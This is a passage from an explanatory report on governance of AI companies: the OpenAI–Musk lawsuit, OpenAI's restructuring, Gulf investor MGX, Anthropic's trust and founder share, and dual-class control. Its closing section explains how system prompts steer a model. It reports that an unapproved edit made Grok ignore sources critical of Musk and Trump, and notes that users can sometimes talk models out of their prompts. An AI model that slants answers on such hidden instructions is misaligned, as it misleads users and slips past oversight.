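The record therefore shows that information reached Musk after he left and that Zilis asked him how she should handle her position, but not that she voted as he wished or that he changed any decision at OpenAI through her. The arrangement broke down in 2023, when Musk began building his own AI company, xAI, and Zilis left OpenAI's board. Her departure was one of the three that gave Altman's critics their majority.

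### How the lawsuit ended

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped to fund and that Microsoft had assisted them. He asked for $134 billion and for OpenAI to return to nonprofit status. An early difficulty for his case was that his donations might not have created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question "a toss-up" when she refused to halt OpenAI's reorganisation (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

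On 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk or whether Microsoft had exercised improper influence.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. His lawyer told the Daily Journal that the evidence on the undecided claim was "quite strong". According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the question of when Musk should have sued was one of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

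### The structure since 2025

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer position on OpenAI's board in late 2023, which let its representative attend meetings and see confidential information. It gave up the position in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft said it no longer needed the position because the new board had made good progress.

OpenAI made a larger change in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

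| | November 2023 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | The nonprofit's board controls the for-profit company | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Foundation's stake | Control, plus any profits above the investors' caps | About 26% of the shares |
| Microsoft's stake | A minority share with capped returns | About 27% of the shares, then worth about $135 billion, with no cap |
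| Microsoft's licence | Excludes AGI, and OpenAI's board decides when it has arrived | Covers models until 2032, including AGI. An independent panel must confirm any claim to have reached AGI. |
| Computing power | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft gives up its right to match rival offers, but OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion of its services |

By 2026 Microsoft and the Foundation each held about 23% of OpenAI. Microsoft's shares do not give it the right to choose directors, so it is still a large funder without a board seat.

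OpenAI is a Delaware company with its headquarters in California, and it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states before it could reorganise. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, required the Foundation to keep its power over the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the Foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release. OpenAI must also tell Jennings's office in advance about significant changes to its governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, secured similar commitments.

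These conditions give two elected officials a continuing reason to ask questions, a kind of scrutiny the old board never faced in practice. The separation between the Foundation and the company is much weaker. According to Courthouse News, the Foundation had eight directors in May 2026, and seven of them made up the company's board. The eighth was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. If the company's board made a bad decision, nearly the same people would have to overrule it.

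### Would a dismissal hold now?

The directors could still dismiss Altman. They had that legal power in 2023 too, and WilmerHale found that they had used it within their discretion, so a stronger legal right would not have prevented the decision from being reversed.

Some of the pressure on the directors would be weaker today. OpenAI can buy computing power from several suppliers, so Microsoft would find it harder to present itself as the only alternative. OpenAI also has about 4,500 employees, and any single employer would struggle to hire them all in a weekend. But rivals such as Anthropic and Google could still recruit the most important researchers.

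The financial pressure would be far greater. According to People Matters, OpenAI's valuation had passed $850 billion by the time of the trial, about ten times the figure in the 2023 share sale. The company has more investors, including an Abu Dhabi fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, and has been preparing to sell shares to the public. A sudden dismissal could cost employees and shareholders a great deal of money.

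The board's membership also makes another attempt to dismiss Altman less likely. He is a director again, and D'Angelo is the only one of the four directors who dismissed him still on the board. The others joined after Altman's return, some after he had discussed the new board with Microsoft. They are not necessarily loyal to him, but they know that the previous board was overruled when it dismissed him.

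A dismissal carried out as it was in 2023 would therefore probably fail again. A board might succeed if it warned Microsoft, gave the staff specific reasons and had a successor who would defend the decision in public. The safety committee can also stop a dangerous model without removing anyone, a power the old directors lacked in this form. But the committee has to know about the model before release, and in 2022 OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT from social media.

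## Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed: a national security adviser who funds AI companies

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. A serving security official therefore oversees stakes in three competing American AI companies.

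### Who could stop him

Tahnoon is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the federation's capital and richest emirate. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* lists a large state investment fund, a bank and a conglomerate among the organisations he oversees. The list includes G42, an Abu Dhabi group that builds data centres and sells AI services. G42 and the state investor Mubadala were MGX's founding partners.

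These are formal positions, but few people can hold him accountable for how he uses them. Emirati voters choose half the members of the Federal National Council, which only advises the government. The president could dismiss Tahnoon, but they are family and both want to make the UAE an AI power.

G42's board includes outsiders, among them Brad Smith of Microsoft and the American investor Egon Durban, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. But Tahnoon chairs the board, and Microsoft is a minority shareholder with large business interests in the Emirates. US regulators and courts can restrict what his companies do in America, but they cannot decide who runs them.

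### What MGX has bought

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes MGX's early data-centre projects. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the dates of the 2026 investments, and Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuations. The amounts below are totals for whole projects or funding rounds, and MGX supplied only part of each.

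| When | Investment | Total size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Data-centre fund with Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners | Up to $100 billion | Confirmed |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI | $500 billion planned | Confirmed |
| October 2025 | Existing OpenAI shares | Unknown; the sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion | Reported |
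| January 2026 | xAI, which later merged with SpaceX | $20 billion | Confirmed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, as a co-leader of the round | $30 billion, at a $380 billion valuation | Confirmed |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, as a co-leader of the round | $122 billion | Confirmed |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion, at a $965 billion valuation | Confirmed |
| November 2026 | More Anthropic shares, in its public offering | Unknown | Reported |
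| November 2026 | A possible new OpenAI round involving Gulf funds | $20–30 billion | Reported talks only |

MGX and its partners have also bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it.

MGX told Bloomberg that it had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake after the first day of trading, Varghese reports. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value that day at roughly $1.75 trillion, so the gain equals a little over 1% of that value. The full stake is larger because it also includes what MGX paid, but it is still a small minority.

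Less is known about the rights attached to these investments. Neither Varghese nor Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026) mentions a board seat, a veto or special voting rights at any of the AI developers. Investors who lead a round usually help negotiate its terms, so MGX may have obtained more rights than ordinary shareholders. Voting rights alone would give MGX little influence at Anthropic, where, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a special share lets the founders largely keep control.

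### How a small shareholder could still have influence

In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a message that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". According to WIRED, which obtained the message, Amodei also worried that an implied promise of money in later rounds could give investors "soft power" and make their other requests harder to refuse. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without accepting conditions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

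The memo is good evidence of how Amodei saw the risk, because he was writing to his own staff and admitting something awkward. He wrote it before MGX co-led the February 2026 round, so it does not show whether MGX later made any such request.

Anthropic now has less reason to fear losing a Gulf investor. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI may be more exposed, because it was signing agreements in Abu Dhabi while regional funds reportedly discussed joining its next funding round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). MGX also takes a risk if it makes difficult demands, since it may be kept out of the next funding round.

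**Sites and electricity.** G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE government could delay permits or, in a serious dispute, cut the power. Either step would damage its own investment and its reputation with other foreign companies, and OpenAI has computers elsewhere. The threat would become more serious if OpenAI came to rely on the campus for a large share of its work.

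Private companies often give large investors financial reports that competitors cannot see. In October 2026 MGX's directors reviewed revenue growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such reviews are normal for an investment fund, but MGX owns parts of rival companies and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the UAE's national security adviser. There is no public evidence that MGX received technical secrets or passed one company's information to another.

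**Government contracts.** OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, officials use OpenAI's models to check permit applications against government rules. Under another, Mubadala uses AI to analyse investments. A third is a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

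The funding, the data centre and the contracts would each give Tahnoon limited leverage on their own, but an OpenAI executive considering a request from G42 would have to think about all three together. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2023 because it supplied OpenAI with both money and computers, but it had no role in running a government.

### The chip agreement and the Trump family's crypto company

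The UAE needs American chips to run its data centres, and the US government decides how many it can buy. Tahnoon sought the chips from Joe Biden's administration, whose officials worried that China might gain access to Emirati data centres. G42 had worked closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei. US intelligence officials had also reportedly found that G42 supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles.

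Tahnoon also did business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by Trump, his sons and the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Many of the dates below come from *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee.

| When | Business dealings | US government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | A company linked to Tahnoon agrees to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty | Trump takes office four days later |
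| March 2025 | | Tahnoon meets Trump in Washington |
| May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance | The Commerce Department drops a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to the UAE. The two governments announce a preliminary chip agreement. |
| November 2025 | | The Commerce Department lets G42 buy 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips |
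| August 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports that Tahnoon and co-investors hold 49% of a company World Liberty created to open a bank | A US banking regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier |

The preliminary agreement would let the UAE import about 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Biden's rule would have limited the country to far fewer. The 35,000 chips approved in November were about a third of G42's planned annual share.

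World Liberty confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the $500 million transaction took place. The payment details are less certain because they come from The Wall Street Journal's reporting on company documents and unnamed sources. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) relays that the first instalment was $250 million, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities, and that at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs. According to Senate Banking Democrats, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

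Trump has repeatedly said that his crypto businesses create no conflicts of interest. When reporters asked about the stake in February 2026, he said he did not know about it and that his sons handled the business.

The dates alone establish a conflict of interest. Trump's family took a large payment from a foreign official whose company needed permission from the government Trump was about to lead. The payment was a problem even if it never affected a decision, because the public could no longer be confident that Trump would judge the company's request on its merits.

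The evidence does not show that the payment led the United States to approve G42's chip purchase. Trump dropped the Biden rule for every country it covered. On the day the Commerce Department approved G42's purchase, it gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company that is not among World Liberty's reported investors. There was also a policy argument for selling. While helping to negotiate the agreement, Sacks argued that the Gulf states would turn to China if the United States refused.

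Senate Banking Democrats list ten decisions that helped the UAE and write that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim. A list of favourable decisions does not show whether the UAE did unusually well, because it leaves out requests that Washington refused. Stronger evidence would be a message linking the investment to the chips, or records of Trump overruling officials who had advised against the sale.

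### What US investment review covers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury Department chairs, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can attach conditions to a deal or refer it to the president, who alone can prohibit it. The committee's regulations (31 CFR part 800) cover any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it. A holding of 10% or less does not count as control if it is solely a passive investment.

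CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in companies that handle sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. For this, the investor must gain at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, a board observer or the right to nominate one
- a role in important decisions about the sensitive technology or data, beyond voting its shares

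Ordinary financial information does not count. Foreign governments must notify CFIUS of some larger deals, generally when they acquire at least 25% of the votes. If MGX holds a small stake in an AI company and has none of the listed rights, the stake probably falls outside the rules, even though MGX's chairman is a foreign security official.

CFIUS examined G42's investment in the American chip maker Cerebras, in a review that threatened to delay Cerebras's public offering. The committee cleared the investment in March 2025. Two months later, the Treasury announced a faster process for investors it already knew, which the UAE had reportedly sought for years. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so it may have reviewed MGX's stakes in AI developers without the public knowing.

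The rules are a reasonable way to stop foreign investors from gaining control of American companies or access to their secrets. They do much less about the leverage Amodei described, because the hope of future investment, a data centre in Abu Dhabi or a contract with the Emirati government does not give an investor rights in a company.

### Has a funder changed a model?

No public evidence shows that Tahnoon, MGX or G42 changed the general version of a frontier model, or caused a company to release, delay or withhold one. The closest known case is a special version of ChatGPT for the UAE. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, February 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were adapting it to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Albergotti it was for the Emirati government's use. One person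 who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

The plan was to adjust an existing model through post-training, leaving the version offered elsewhere unchanged. The details were unsettled, and a hope about the result does not prove that OpenAI agreed to it. The project also does not show that MGX's investment was decisive, because OpenAI was already testing a local version for students in Estonia, and any government that pays for a service can ask for changes to it.

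On the day of Albergotti's report, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) set out limits on such changes. Local versions may differ in language or tone, but not in "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI made these promises for products it offers directly to consumers, so a custom version for government staff might not have to meet the rule on balance. OpenAI's bans on helping with persecution and mass surveillance apply everywhere.

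Influence could also affect what a company is willing to say. In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper warning about authoritarian governments, especially China's. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points out that the paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which he calls "a repressive and authoritarian monarchy", owned part of the company. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid offending an investor or embarrassing itself, or it may have been writing only about competition with China. An earlier draft that criticised the UAE would help settle the question, but no such draft is public.

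## Trustees and founders who cannot easily be voted out: Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can vote them out, so if enough investors lose confidence in a chief executive, they can choose directors who will replace him. AI companies have two main ways to take that power away from ordinary investors. A company can let an outside body fill seats on its board, as OpenAI does with its foundation and Anthropic does with a trust. It can also give its founders far more votes than their stake would normally carry, as Meta and SpaceX do and as Anthropic has done since it went public in November 2026.

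### Who Anthropic's trustees are

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company argued that this status was not enough. Directors may consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors have strong reasons to put stockholders first. A person harmed by an AI model may own no shares and have no contract with the company.

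Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. The company called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen new members themselves. Four people were serving when Anthropic published its share prospectus in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

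- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original five still serving
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in mid-2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

The fifth seat was empty. The original group included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, but none of the four current trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may suit a group whose main task is choosing directors, but it is a weakness if the directors ask the trustees whether a particular model is dangerous.

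*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. A majority of the trustees makes each appointment, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The advance notice gives a senior manager the chance to comment on people who will help choose her supervisors, though not to veto their appointment.

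The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a trustee can hope to work at Anthropic even if a rule bars them from owning its stock. A waiting period of a year or two before trustees could join the company would help.

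### What the trustees can do

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. According to Anthropic, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, an official in Trump's first White House, also hold board seats filled by the Trust. The Trust needs further approval to fill one of its four seats.

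A company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive, so four directors who agreed could normally replace Dario Amodei. The trustees have much less power. Anthropic told investors that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees can advise, and the company must warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To stop Anthropic from releasing a model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. By contrast, OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that can stop a release directly.

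The trustees have not always used their power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on 7 October, loops (2026) noted that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three who were not, and the company's charter allowed the chief executive to break a tie. So for several months the Trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one. The vacancy may have been harmless, since finding a good director takes time, but the trustees could have filled it whenever they agreed on a candidate.

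The Trust can influence Anthropic and has chosen directors. There is no public case of those directors outvoting management, so there is no evidence yet that the Trust has changed what Anthropic did with a model. The lack of open conflict is hard to interpret, because directors and managers usually settle disagreements in private.

### What the listing changed

Before the listing, Anthropic's founders had no extra votes. The company asked its private shareholders to approve a change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its new charter created a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share pays them nothing but carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally.

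| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Four directors | The Trust elects them | The Trust elects them |
| Three directors | Common shareholders elect two, and investors with preferred shares elect one | All voting shareholders elect them together, but the founders' share outvotes everyone else |
| Founders | Ordinary votes only | 50.1% of the general vote, plus any ordinary shares they own |
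| Public investors | None | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% |
| Employees | No special share | A special share, Class E, that votes only on limited matters |

The investors' own seat on the board was therefore the clearest loss. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic by Zinner's account, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. They also supply Anthropic with computing power, so their contracts may give them influence that their shares do not.

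Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as warning that people who buy the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on.

The founders have to act as a group. If most of them cannot agree, their share follows the public shares' vote, so outside investors gain real influence only when the founders are divided. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. The board then splits into three groups elected in different years, which makes a quick takeover harder. The Trust's share has no end date, so the trustees should become more powerful as the founders leave.

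### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic has always left stockholders a way around the Trust. In 2023 it described "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the Trust gained more seats. Critics thought these provisions might defeat the Trust's purpose. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

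Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, who wrote a paper on such bodies with Idan Reiter, sees the same provision as a strength. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried expects trustees who could be removed to avoid extreme decisions and back down when investors strongly object. Fried called this an untested theory about what would happen under pressure.

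He was speaking in June, before the founders had their special share. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the power to restrain the trustees now lies mostly with the people they are meant to restrain. Wall Street's veto would matter much less, because outside investors could do little without the founders.

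According to loops, the charter in force in early October gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders. Any other way to override the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A second unpublished contract, a voting agreement, might also have limited whom the Trust could appoint. loops urged Anthropic to release both, which is reasonable because outsiders cannot judge how independent the trustees are without knowing who can dismiss them and how many votes it takes.

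### How extra votes work

Founders more commonly keep control by having the company issue two kinds of shares, one with ten votes per share and the other with one. Both usually have the same claim on profits. The founders keep the ten-vote shares, and the company sells the others to the public.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction b of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder's part of the total vote is then

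10b / (10b + 1 − b).

If b is 0.136, the founder has 1.36 / (1.36 + 0.864), or about 61% of the votes. The founder can therefore win every ordinary vote alone while owning less than a seventh of the company. Under the same formula, the smallest stake that gives a majority is just over one-eleventh, or about 9.1%.

Those are roughly Mark Zuckerberg's numbers at Meta, which builds its own frontier models. He holds about 61% of the votes. Selling new shares to the public slowly dilutes his control. If Meta increased its share count by 5% and he bought none of the new shares, his stake would fall to about 13% and his votes to just under 60%. The company would have to increase its share count by about half before he lost his majority.

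Elon Musk has a similar advantage at SpaceX, which owns xAI's models. Reports from before the two companies merged gave him about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of the votes. If all his shares had ten votes and everyone else's had one, 42% of the shares would carry about 88% of the votes. The lower figure may mean that other people also own ten-vote shares, or that some of Musk's shares have only one vote. The merger then gave new SpaceX shares to xAI's owners, including Musk, so the older percentages are no longer exact. In May 2026 SpaceX filed to sell Class A shares to the public, with Musk as chief executive (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

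Ten-vote shares would not have kept Anthropic's founders in control for long. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, and their combined holding is roughly a tenth of the company. With ten votes a share, they would have about 52% of the vote if every other share had one vote. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would reduce their combined holding to 2% and, by the same calculation, their share of the vote to 17%. The Class F share avoids this problem because its 50.1% of the vote doesn't depend on how many other shares the founders own.

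Zuckerberg once wanted something similar. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to issue shares without votes so that he could give away most of his fortune and keep control. Shareholders sued, and in 2017 the company dropped the plan a few days before he was due to testify. Anthropic's founders got their share before the public could buy stock, so there were no public shareholders to object.

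### When outside shareholders vote to end it

Investors at Meta have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes, so he can defeat any such proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. At Facebook's 2019 meeting, the proposal failed although more than four-fifths of the votes from outside investors supported it.

Even if such a proposal passed, it would usually only advise the board. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, changing how many votes a share carries normally requires the directors to propose an amendment and the shareholders to approve it. A founder with 61% of the votes can block the amendment. Investors in Texas companies such as SpaceX may find it harder even to submit a proposal, because a 2025 state law lets some listed companies accept proposals only from shareholders with at least $1 million of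 stock or 3% of the votes.

These votes still show what outside investors think. A founder who loses the support of four-fifths of them can't plausibly say that they are happy with the arrangement. Directors and journalists can ask him about the result, and it may make new investors cautious, but none of this obliges him to do anything.

The directors of such a company can still refuse a merger, reject a pay package or dismiss the founder as chief executive. But a founder with a majority of the votes can then elect new directors, who can give him his job back. At a company like Meta, the founder could do this under the ordinary rules, whereas OpenAI's board lost in 2023 to its staff and its largest funder, neither of which had a vote.

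Anthropic's board is in a stronger position because the company's founders can elect three directors but cannot replace the Trust's four by a general vote. The founders also cannot rewrite the charter without the board's help. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei, he could return only if the trustees changed their minds or he found a way to overrule them.

### Is protection from shareholders a good thing?

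Anthropic's case for protecting directors from removal by shareholders is based on harms that do not appear in the company's accounts. If releasing a model early earns $1 billion and exposes other people to $10 billion of damage, shareholders who will not pay for the damage may still want the release. Directors will find it harder to refuse if those shareholders can remove them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the Trust to focus mainly on extreme risks of this kind and to stay out of ordinary business decisions.

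Extra votes also make a hostile takeover almost impossible. Someone could buy every share that Anthropic has sold to the public and still lose a general vote to the founders. This is an advantage for a company that worries about authoritarian governments getting hold of its technology, but it doesn't prevent the softer pressure that a large investor can apply by promising more money later.

Investors do not seem to have lost much by giving up their votes. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that extra votes improve a company, because founders can insist on them only when investors are eager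 to buy, and the companies that attract such investors may already be the strongest. Share prices also do not measure harm to people who own no shares.

The case against protecting founders from removal is that it works just as well for a founder who is wrong. A ten-vote share doesn't require its owner to care about safety, so Zuckerberg could use his votes to resist investors who wanted a reckless release or investors who wanted a safer one. Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but the founders' share will carry the same votes if their judgement gets worse.

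A founder who controls a company but owns little of it also has less personal reason to be careful with other people's money. Zuckerberg bears about 14 cents of each dollar that Meta's shareholders lose. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, the seven together will bear about two cents of each dollar that its shareholders lose. A company that says it would put safety before profit may partly intend this, since its founders would also lose less by delaying a profitable model. Investors who care mainly about returns have less reason to like this arrangement.

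Trustees can fail in a different way. Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 on the condition that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. Those directors chose their own successors. In 2021 they decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee, against Unilever's wishes. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel.

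Some of that loss probably had other causes, since many things affect the value of a company of Unilever's size in a given year. Fried also counts only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors, and two of them are Anthropic and OpenAI. Three cases are too few to show that trusts usually fail, but they do suggest that guardians should expect resistance when they use their power, and that they may end up worse off if the owners can find a way around them.

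Fried's advice to judge such arrangements over decades seems to apply to founders too. Bernanke and Stubbs may be excellent trustees, but the rules will also govern whoever replaces them. When Facebook went public in 2012, it warned investors that if Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control could pass to a successor he had chosen. Investors who trusted Zuckerberg would then depend on someone they might not know.

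### The same questions for trustees and founders

| Question | Anthropic's trustees | Anthropic's founders | A founder with Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they decide? | Who fills four of seven board seats | Who fills the other three, and most shareholder votes | Who fills every board seat, and most shareholder votes |
| How did they get the position? | Other trustees chose them | They started the company, and it created a special share for them | He started the company and kept shares with extra votes |
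| Who can remove them? | The other trustees, by not renewing their terms, or whoever has the votes to change the Trust | The board can dismiss them from their jobs but cannot take their special share | The board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace the board |
| Whose agreement do they need? | A majority of the trustees | A majority of the founders | Nobody's |
| Do they gain from higher profits? | No | Yes, though they have pledged to give most of the money away | Yes |
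| When does their control end? | No fixed date | When fewer than three founders remain | When he sells or gives away enough shares |

Of the three, the founder with ten-vote shares is the hardest to remove. Courts can still hold him to the legal duties of a controlling shareholder, but normally only after someone sues.

The trustees do worse on openness. A listed company has to publish regular reports and hold annual meetings, so Zuckerberg and the Amodeis face public questions about how they run their businesses. As loops points out, the Trust does not have to file anything, and its members can reappoint one another every year without explaining why. In Bovens's terms, the trustees are a forum for Anthropic's directors, but nobody outside the company clearly fills that role for the trustees.

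Anthropic could fix some of this without giving shareholders more power. The trustees could publish a yearly account of whom they appointed, what they were warned about and when they disagreed with management. They could also limit how many terms a trustee may serve, as Congress did for FBI directors after Hoover. Neither step would expose the company to a hostile buyer or to pressure for quick profits, so the usual arguments for protecting trustees from shareholders don't count against them.

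## People with access to the controls: xAI's Grok and Starlink in Ukraine

People can also control an AI system through technical access, without any votes. In 2025, changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly embarrassed the company. Grok runs on its own website and on X, the social network Musk also owns. xAI blamed two of the incidents on people who had acted without permission. Musk needs no permission, and in 2022 he reportedly ordered staff at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to cut off Ukrainian soldiers' internet service during an advance.

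### How a system prompt steers a model

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it, starting with the system prompt. An instruction there to answer in French makes French words far more likely from the start of the answer, without any change to the model's weights.

Companies also train their models to give system prompts priority. xAI (2025) calls them "high-priority instructions" in its safety framework and trains Grok to obey an "instruction hierarchy", which normally ranks the company's instructions above the user's.

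A system prompt is a text file that the software loads into every conversation. Anyone who can save a new version can change the answers that all of a product's users receive, often within minutes, whereas retraining a model takes a lot of computing power and usually a round of tests. Companies may keep separate prompts for separate products, so an edit to the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X might not affect the website.

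A prompt doesn't give complete control. Users can sometimes talk a model out of following it, and habits from training can override it.

### Four Grok episodes in 2025

VentureBeat reported that in February an X user who posts as "Wyatt Walls" shared screenshots of an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction was visible because xAI let users read Grok's prompts. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said Musk was not involved.

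xAI removed the instruction after users complained, and Babuschkin had confirmed this by 23 February, according to The Decoder (2025). It is unclear how long the line had been there. On his account, one person could change the live prompt without a colleague's approval.

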